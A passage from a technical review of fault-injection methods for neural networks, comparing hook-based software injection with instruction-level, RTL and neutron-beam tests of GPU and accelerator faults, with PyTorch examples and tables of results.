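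Rectangular blocks of errors in a GPU's output have been attributed to scheduling faults. A GPU divides a matrix multiplication into tiles, and if it assigns or synchronises the threads for one tile incorrectly, most of that tile may be wrong. Error-correcting memory (ECC) removes many of the errors that affect a single value or a line of values, but few of the rectangular ones, so these make up a larger share of the errors that remain. An experiment that flips one activation at a time therefore omits an important class of errors on a GPU with ECC.

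### Permanent faults

The effect of a permanent fault depends on how the chip distributes the work. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs and 512 outputs and runs on a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers. The chip needs 16 tiles of weights, and a defective weight register holds one weight from each. If the top exponent bit of this register is stuck at 1, the following code imitates the fault in an FP16 model:

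```python
original = layer.weight.data.clone()       # needed to undo the fault
bits = layer.weight.data.view(torch.int16)
bits[5::128, 7::128] |= 1 << 14            # same register in all 16 tiles
```

The code forces the bit to 1 in 16 weights, which are 128 places apart in each direction. On a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, the same defect would affect only four weights. If the chip split the tiles equally between two 128 by 128 grids and only one was faulty, the defect would affect eight of the 16 weights. The PyTorch model doesn't include the grid size or how the chip assigns tiles to grids. The code would also have to force the bit in every other layer that uses the faulty grid, with a pattern that fits that layer's size.

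*FLARE* (2026), a method for locating stuck-bit defects, points out that when a loaded weight's bit differs from the stuck value, every product computed with that weight is wrong. Errors from successive tiles can also add up in the same output.

Changing weights cannot imitate a stuck bit in a link that carries running sums, so Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, wrote their own matrix multiplication, which applies the fault at the right step of each sum. They tested four image classifiers with one stuck bit at a time. In most cases, stuck fraction bits hardly affected accuracy, except in the links carrying running sums. An experimenter who tests only weights and activations could wrongly conclude that stuck fraction bits are always harmless.

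On a GPU, the error pattern is harder to predict because the hardware assigns blocks of work to its processors while the program runs. The same defect may affect different outputs in two runs of the same layer. In their simulations of permanent faults, however, Tung and colleagues found that errors often repeated every 2, 4, 8 or 16 places within each group of 32 output addresses (the size of the GPU's thread groups). The spacing depended on the faulty unit and the number format. Injecting errors at independent random positions would not reproduce this spacing.

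### Addresses, control logic and crashes

Hook-based campaigns report almost no crashes. A hook normally returns a tensor of the right shape at a valid address, and later layers can multiply and add whatever numbers it contains, including infinity and NaN. The program can still crash if it uses a corrupted number as an index or an array size, as in the mixture-of-experts failure at ByteDance, but few layers use numbers this way.

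Registers hold addresses and loop counters as well as activations, so register faults stop programs much more often. Chai and colleagues injected faults into six language models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. When they flipped one of a register's low-order bits (bits 0 to 12), about 17% of runs ended in a detected unrecoverable error (DUE), while less than 1% produced silently wrong output. In an FP32 activation, these bits all belong to the fraction, and flipping one with a hook would do almost no harm.

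More than 90% of the DUEs came from invalid addresses, registers or operands. The researchers also examined 200 silent errors and attributed 11% of them to wrong addresses. In one case, the GPU computed the right number but stored it in the wrong place. A hook could imitate this by overwriting one element with another's value, but it would also have to fill the location that never received its result, and the correct value there depends on what the memory held before.

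In the beam tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, DUEs were more common than silent errors for every network. They were up to five times as common in ResNet and the object detector Faster R-CNN as in the simpler detector YOLO. The researchers attribute this to the first two networks having to synchronise the GPU with the main processor more often. A comparison based on hooks would miss this difference because it arises outside the layers' arithmetic.

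Tung and colleagues found that permanent faults in the control circuits of a GPU processor often silently corrupted 20% to 75% of its output instead of causing a crash. Many of the wrong values were zeros, because the processor had skipped the calculation or failed to store the result.

### Working out the pattern

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that PyTorchFI cannot inject faults into registers, but argue that an experimenter can translate such faults into one or more bit flips in one or more activations, and that high-level models run 10,000 to a million times faster than low-level ones. The speed argument is strong, since He and colleagues estimate that a statistically useful register-transfer-level (RTL) campaign for their study would have taken more than 100 million CPU-hours.

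The translation argument is correct for silent errors, as long as the hook can also write arbitrary values. Any fault that corrupts a layer's output without causing a crash leaves a set of wrong numbers there, and a hook can write the same numbers. But the experimenter also has to know which sets of wrong numbers a given chip produces, and how often. PyTorchFI does not provide this information, but three later methods do, in different ways.

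**FIdelity** derives the patterns from a general description of the accelerator. It targets flip-flops, the one-bit storage cells in a chip's logic. For each type of flip-flop, the user states how many cycles it holds a value, which multipliers use that value and for how long, and which outputs those multipliers compute. An algorithm then lists every output that a flipped bit could corrupt. FIdelity calls the length of this list the *reuse factor*. The table shows its results for a convolution on NVDLA, an accelerator whose design Nvidia has published.

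| Where the bit flips | Share of flip-flops | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before the on-chip buffer | 2.5% | All that use this input |
| Weight, before the on-chip buffer | 4.8% | A whole feature map |
| Input, between buffer and multipliers | 16.2% | 16, at the same position in neighbouring feature maps |
| Weight, between buffer and multipliers | 21.6% | Up to 16 neighbours in one row of a feature map |
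| Running sum or output | 37.9% | One |
| Local control | 5.7% | One, with an unpredictable value |
| Global control | 11.3% | Many or all |

A hook that flips one bit of one activation can imitate faults in at most the 37.9% of flip-flops that hold running sums and outputs, and it misrepresents some of the faults in running sums.

A hook can reproduce the pattern once it is known. In a fully connected layer on this chip, a wrong input on its way to the multipliers affects 16 consecutive outputs. The hook below, written for an FP16 model, adds the resulting error to each of these outputs.

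```python
image, i, first = 0, 40, 64      # image, faulty input, first wrong output

def flip_shared_input(module, inputs, output):
    x = inputs[0][image, i]
    wrong = (x.view(torch.int16) ^ (1 << 14)).view(torch.float16)
    weights = module.weight[first:first + 16, i]
    corrupted = output.clone()
    corrupted[image, first:first + 16] += (wrong - x) * weights
    return corrupted
```

The hook flips the bit in the input and recalculates the 16 outputs from the changed input, instead of flipping bits in the outputs. The hook reflects the chip's design only in the number 16 and the choice of `first`, which should be a multiple of 16 here.

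To estimate a failure rate for the whole accelerator, He and colleagues combine the results for all layers r and flip-flop types c:

FIT = FIT_raw × N × Σᵣ tᵣ Σ_c s_c × (1 − idle) × (1 − masked)

FIT_raw is the fault rate of one flip-flop, N is the number of flip-flops, tᵣ is the layer's share of the running time, and s_c is the share of flip-flops of that type. "Idle" is the probability that such a flip-flop is not in use during the layer. "Masked" is the share of injections that leave the model's answer acceptable, and it is the only term that has to be measured by fault injection.

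FIdelity checked its patterns against 60,000 RTL injections in layers from several networks. In all 8,262 cases where a fault in the data path changed the output, it correctly predicted which outputs would be wrong and their exact values. For 138 faults in local control, it correctly predicted which output would be wrong but not its value, for which it uses a random number.

FIdelity treats every fault in active global control logic as a failure of the whole system. This is a little too strict, since about 9.5% of these faults did not affect the final answer. Only 72 of the 60,000 injections ended in a time-out, all caused by global control faults. By subtraction, more than 1,500 other global control faults let the layer finish with wrong outputs. The simulation covered one layer at a time, so it could not measure how often such a fault would crash a complete system.

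***Thales*** adds the probability of each fault to FIdelity's patterns. It treats an activation leaving one layer and the same activation entering the next as separate fault sites, because the chip keeps them in different flip-flops. To a hook they are the same tensor. The faults are also spread very unevenly: in the object detector YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolution was about 60 times as likely to suffer one as a weight in the twelfth. The expected accuracy after a fault is

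Σⱼ pⱼ × [uⱼAⱼ + (1 − uⱼ)A₀]

where pⱼ is the probability that the fault hits site j, uⱼ is the share of the time that the hardware for this site is in use, Aⱼ is the accuracy with a fault there, and A₀ is the accuracy without one.

Hardware usage matters because small networks leave much of a chip idle. On a 32-by-32 systolic array, CifarNet used 26% of the hardware and ResNet-18 used 37%. With these figures, the formula came within 0.7% and 1.6% of the accuracy measured by RTL injection. Assuming full use raised the errors to 4.3% and 6.4%. The comparison used only 20 images, so it tests the method's arithmetic more than it measures the general accuracy of these networks.

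ENFOR-SA, a tool by Tonetto and colleagues, simulates the affected part of the hardware instead of predicting the pattern. PyTorch runs the model up to the target layer, where a hook takes over. The tool sends one tile of activations and one of weights to an RTL simulation of a systolic array, flips a bit in a chosen register at a chosen cycle, and puts the result back into the layer's output. PyTorch then runs the rest of the model.

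This approach can reveal patterns that an experimenter would be unlikely to guess. Each multiplier in the array has a control bit that, when set to 1, makes it replace its running sum with the one from the multiplier above. The bit should be 0 during a calculation. If a fault flips it to 1, the multiplier also passes the faulty bit down, so the error spreads to every multiplier below it in the column. Faults near the top of the array therefore do the most damage.

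On average over ten image models, ENFOR-SA was 6% slower than injecting faults purely in software, and at worst 14.7% slower. The overhead is small because ENFOR-SA simulates only one tile on an 8-by-8 grid of multipliers, which takes 0.04 milliseconds. On a 64-by-64 grid, one tile takes 49 milliseconds, so the overhead could be much higher for a larger accelerator. The tool covers only transient faults in the grid, and the tests used only eight-bit models. It does not simulate faults in the memory, the data transfers or the processor that controls the accelerator, so it cannot measure how often such faults would crash the system.

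ENFOR-SA needs the chip's RTL design, which Nvidia does not publish for its data-centre GPUs. For these, Tung and colleagues suggest sampling errors from the statistics of their own simulations. The injector would first select the faulty unit and the affected positions, then set each value to zero, infinity, NaN or another wrong number. In their results, 51% of the wrong values were zeros and only 1% were infinities or NaNs. Fewer than 40% of the remaining errors were single bit flips, the error model most hook-based campaigns use.

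The share of zeros may be different in a real model, though. The test programs started with output memory full of zeros, so a result that the GPU never stored counted as a zero. PyTorch usually reuses memory without clearing it, so if the GPU failed to store a result, the memory would still hold a number from an earlier calculation.

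## Do the results hold when faults are injected closer to the hardware?

Researchers test this by injecting faults into the same model at two levels and comparing the results. So far, the results match on which bits are dangerous and roughly match on which image models are weak. But failure rates can differ by a factor of ten, and the best protection at one level is sometimes not the best at another.

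### Where the levels agree

*MRFI* compared its hook-based injections on the image classifier VGG-16 in FP32 with those of Saca-FI, which simulates the microarchitecture of a neural-network accelerator. In the first test, the researchers flipped one bit of a random activation and counted the classification errors for each bit position. With both tools, most errors came from flips in the high exponent bits. In the second test, they increased the number of flips, and accuracy fell in a similar way with both tools. *MRFI* attributes the remaining differences to how the accelerator moves data and how the compiler translates the model.

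This is good evidence that hooks can find the sensitive bits, but it is a weak test of anything else. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small FP32 number makes it enormous wherever the chip stores it, so almost any two tools that flip bits in FP32 values would agree. The paper tests a single network and gives no numerical measure of agreement, so it can't show whether the failure rates are accurate or whether both tools would rank two models in the same order. Saca-FI is also an imperfect reference because, according to Tonetto and colleagues, simulators of this kind leave out pipeline registers and control signals.

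The comparison also doesn't show how often faults reach the exponent. When Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a GPU, the exponent bits flipped least often, which they attribute to the simpler circuits that compute exponents. For defects like these, a campaign that gives every bit the same chance of flipping would produce too many exponent errors.

Tonetto and colleagues tested ten image models, which gives better evidence about rankings. The table shows how often a fault changed the top class under software injection and in their RTL simulation.

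| Model | Software | RTL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| DeiT-S | 9.02% | 0.85% | 10.6 |
| ResNet18 | 1.76% | 0.64% | 2.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 2.11% | 0.60% | 3.5 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.76% | 0.29% | 2.6 |
| ResNeXt64 | 1.02% | 0.19% | 5.4 |
| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.5 |

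Of the 45 pairs of models, 37 have the same order at both levels, and the rank correlation is 0.83. However, no single factor converts the software rates into hardware rates, because the ratio of software rate to hardware rate varies from 1.6 to 10.9. It is largest for the two transformers. DeiT-T looks almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 in software, but slightly less vulnerable in the RTL simulation.

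Rankings among the eight convolutional networks are more reliable. Five pairs changed order, and the networks in each of these pairs differed by at most a factor of 2.2 in the software test.

### Which protection works best?

*Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that rankings can change. It tested protections on three small image classifiers: LeNet5, trained on handwritten digits, and MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

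All three protections limit the size of activations, since very large wrong values do most of the damage. **Ranger** sets a normal range for each layer's activations in advance and moves any value outside that range to the nearest limit. It leaves the weights alone, and clean accuracy stayed the same. **Swap ReLU6** replaces ReLU with a function that also has an upper limit:

ReLU6(x) = min(max(0, x), 6)

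If a bit flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, ReLU6 outputs 6. **Adaptive Clipper** also limits the activations, and fine-tunes the weights to suit those limits. None of these methods can correct a wrong value that stays within the normal range.

For the application-level tests, the researchers used a customised version of PyTorchFI to flip bits in weights and activations. For the instruction-level tests, they adapted NVBitFI to hold one bit at 0 or 1, either in a register or at the input or output of a functional unit (a circuit that carries out instructions). They injected 10,496 register faults and 1,536 functional-unit faults. Each fault affected a single thread on one of the GPU's multiprocessors.

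Single faults in weights caused critical silent data corruption (SDC) in at most 10% of trials, while instruction-level faults caused it in up to 31%. Register faults also caused detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) in up to 47.5% of trials. The application-level tests caused no DUEs because they never corrupt an address.

The application-level campaigns took about 3 hours and the instruction-level ones about 96. The difference would probably be smaller on the same hardware, because the application-level campaigns ran on a six-node cluster with Nvidia V100 GPUs and the instruction-level ones on a workstation with one consumer GPU.

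### Matching the error rates

Because a stuck bit can corrupt many results, Esposito and colleagues counted how often each stuck bit changed a value and divided this by the number of times the program used the register. The resulting bit error rates (BERs) were at most 10⁻⁵. This is very low for a permanently stuck bit, presumably because the register uses included those by the many threads without a fault. The researchers then flipped random bits in weights and activations at rates in the same range.

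They conclude that moving to the instruction level completely changes the ranking of the protections, but their accuracy figures support a weaker claim. The table ranks the four versions of each network from most to least accurate, with "none" for the unprotected one. The rates are the upper ends of the two ranges into which the researchers grouped their results.

| Network and BER | Activation flips | Functional-unit faults |
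|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, 10⁻⁶ | Clipper, Ranger, ReLU6, none | Ranger, none, Clipper, ReLU6 |
| LeNet5, 10⁻⁵ | Clipper, Ranger, ReLU6, none | Clipper, Ranger, ReLU6, none |
| MobileNetV2, 10⁻⁶ | Ranger, none, ReLU6, Clipper | Ranger, Clipper, ReLU6, none |
| MobileNetV2, 10⁻⁵ | Ranger, none, ReLU6, Clipper | Ranger, ReLU6, Clipper, none |
| ResNet18, 10⁻⁶ | Ranger, none, Clipper, ReLU6 | Ranger, none, Clipper, ReLU6 |
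| ResNet18, 10⁻⁵ | Ranger, Clipper, none, ReLU6 | ReLU6, none, Clipper, Ranger |

The most accurate version is the same in four of the six rows, and the whole order is the same in two. In the last row, the order is reversed. Weight flips match the functional-unit faults less well, with the same version being most accurate in only three rows. For MobileNetV2, Swap ReLU6 is the most accurate under weight flips at both rates, while Ranger is the most accurate under functional-unit faults.

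Some of the differences between the ranked methods are tiny. For LeNet5 with functional-unit faults at the higher rate, Adaptive Clipper scores 91.63% and Ranger scores 91.42%, and the paper gives no margins of error.

The reversal for ResNet18 also depends on the measure. Without faults, the version with Swap ReLU6 scores 72.80%, compared with 88.14% for the unprotected network. But relative to its clean accuracy, it lost the least at the higher rate in both tests (2.5% with activation flips and 1.5% with functional-unit faults).

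Parts of the paper are hard to reconcile:

- According to the results section, instruction-level faults favour Adaptive Clipper for MobileNetV2 and application-level faults favour Swap ReLU6. The conclusion gives the opposite.
- For ResNet18, one passage reports that Adaptive Clipper raised critical SDCs from weight faults by 5.2%, and a later one that they stayed constant.
- The clean accuracies of two protected MobileNetV2 networks differ between the two halves of the accuracy table. Adaptive Clipper has 76.40% in one and 84.13% in the other, and Swap ReLU6 has 82.46% and 72.80%. The second figure in each pair is identical to the one for ResNet18, which suggests a copying error. If it isn't one, the two levels tested different networks.

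These problems make it unclear which protection is best for MobileNetV2. They don't affect the finding that the application-level tests missed the DUEs.

### Different levels or different faults?

Although their error rates may match, the two campaigns differed in their error patterns as well as in the level of injection. The instruction-level faults were permanent, so a stuck bit kept corrupting the same bit position in the results of the same thread, whereas the matched flips were scattered over random bits throughout the network. A standard ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so in FP32 a BER of 10⁻⁵ means about 3,500 flipped bits, roughly 110 of them in a top exponent bit.

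A better test of hooks would record which outputs a stuck bit corrupts and then write the same wrong values with a hook. If the rankings still changed, the level of injection would be the cause. The study also has no beam or RTL results, so the greater accuracy of its instruction-level figures is an assumption. It is plausible, but NVBitFI can't inject faults into every part of the chip either.

The study was designed to compare protections, but its figures for the unprotected networks also allow a small comparison of models. LeNet5 lost the largest share of its accuracy with activation flips at the higher rate (23%, compared with 17% for MobileNetV2 and 16% for ResNet18), but the smallest with functional-unit faults (12%, compared with 58% and 24%). A ranking of models can therefore change too. But this comparison covers only three networks on two tasks of very different difficulty, with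 mismatched faults, so it doesn't outweigh the ten-model comparison by Tonetto and colleagues, in which most of the ranking stayed the same.

### Language models on a real GPU

Chai and colleagues injected faults into GPU instructions while two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 were running. With one random bit flip, an average of 21.7% of runs crashed or produced different text. With eight flips, the figure was 85.6%. If each of the eight had independently caused a failure with a probability of 21.7%, the result would have been

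1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ = 85.9%

The steep rise is therefore about what independent faults would produce, with no sign that they make each other worse.

The results for bit positions agree well with those from hook-based studies. Flipping bit 30 of a register, the top exponent bit in FP32, silently changed the output in 23.4% of runs with GPT-2 and 24.2% with Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. The top exponent bit was also the most damaging in LLMFI's tests. Crashes, however, were fairly common at every tested bit position.

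Floating-point instructions accounted for 59% of the silent errors. The remaining 41% came from other instructions, such as the integer arithmetic that computes addresses.

The results on model size also fit those from application-level injection, where Sun and colleagues found that size had no clear effect per fault. In the instruction-level tests, the larger model in each family had a lower overall failure rate, but when Chai and colleagues compared the two sizes on six tasks, the larger model was less reliable in 11 of 18 cases.

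The instruction-level results for layers agree best with those of Xie and colleagues, who found early layers somewhat more vulnerable. The first layer of Llama 3.2 3B had an error rate of almost 30%, far above most later layers. Huang and colleagues found the last few blocks most vulnerable, but only for first-token faults. The instruction-level figures for single layers are rough because 5,000 injections spread over the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B average fewer than 180 per layer.

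The studies disagree about reasoning tasks. Sun and colleagues found that faults reduced performance more on tasks that required more complex reasoning. In the instruction-level tests, faults reduced performance relatively little on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and some models still answered correctly in about 60% of runs with eight faults. GPT-2's share of correct runs on WikiText-2, a test of predicting ordinary text, fell from 68.6% to less than 10%.

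This disagreement may be weak evidence about the effect of the injection level. NVBitFI is so slow that Chai and colleagues could not run whole test sets. They used individual questions that the model always answered correctly without a fault, and one passage each for WikiText-2 and summarisation. GPT-2 solves only 1.14% of GSM8K problems, so a problem it always solves is not typical.

### Beam tests

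In the neutron-beam study of YOLOv3 by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, injecting only single bit flips underestimated critical errors by a factor of 8.66 in the FP32 version and 3.53 in the FP16 version.

Because the two factors differ, the choice of error model also affects the comparison between formats. Single flips in instruction results changed the output in 9.3% of trials for FP16 and 2.9% for FP32, which makes FP16 look about three times as vulnerable. When the researchers also injected random values and zeros, the rates were 27.6% for FP16 and 25.7% for FP32.

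The close match between this mixture and the beam results for critical errors may be partly luck. The researchers injected the same number of faults of each kind, regardless of how often each occurs in hardware. They also used only video frames in which the beam had already caused critical errors, and those frames are probably easier to disturb than typical ones.

Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) tested one protected network, DieHardNet, at all three levels in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*. DieHardNet is a ResNet44 trained with injected faults, with ReLU6 directly after each convolution and a filter that removes NaNs. The table shows the factor by which these changes reduced the damage.

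| Test | What was measured | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Application level, CIFAR-10 | Loss of accuracy | 3.1 times |
| Application level, CIFAR-100 | Loss of accuracy | 2.2 times |
| Instruction level, CIFAR-10 | Critical errors per fault | 106 times |
| Instruction level, CIFAR-100 | Critical errors per fault | 5.9 times |
| Neutron beam, older (Pascal) GPU | Critical errors over time | 3.5 times |
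| Neutron beam, newer (Ampere) GPU without ECC | Critical errors over time | 1.19 times |
| Neutron beam, newer (Ampere) GPU with ECC | Critical errors over time | 2.7 times |

The protection helped in every test at all three levels, but the size of the benefit varied widely. The instruction-level results were further from the beam results than the application-level ones were. Because the measures differ, this doesn't show that application-level injection is more accurate, but it does show that injecting faults closer to the hardware doesn't guarantee a more realistic figure. The factor of 106 is also very uncertain, because it is based on only two critical errors in 2,000 injections.

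The protection also adds a risk that a rate per fault does not measure, because the NaN filter needs extra registers that particles can hit. In the beam tests on the newer GPU without ECC, DieHardNet had 34.5% more harmless silent errors than the unprotected network.

*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* combined more than 70 hours of neutron-beam tests with more than 600 hours of software fault simulation. The researchers identified the faults most likely to reach the output, then designed a protection called MaxiMals to locate and correct them. MaxiMals corrected 90.7% of critical failures and increased running time by as little as 5.61%.

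Beam data can also make a software injector more realistic. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) exposed Google's TPU accelerators to neutrons, protons and heavy ions. The resulting faults corrupted rectangular regions of a layer's output instead of single bits. The researchers built these patterns into a software injector, TPU-FI, whose predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average.

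That is accurate enough to separate models whose failure rates differ by a factor of ten, but perhaps not models with similar rates. In the earlier beam test of vision transformers by Coelho and colleagues, ViT-8 had 1.71 times the error rate of CCT. An injector with an average error of that size could rank the two in the wrong order, unless its estimates for both were off by about the same factor.
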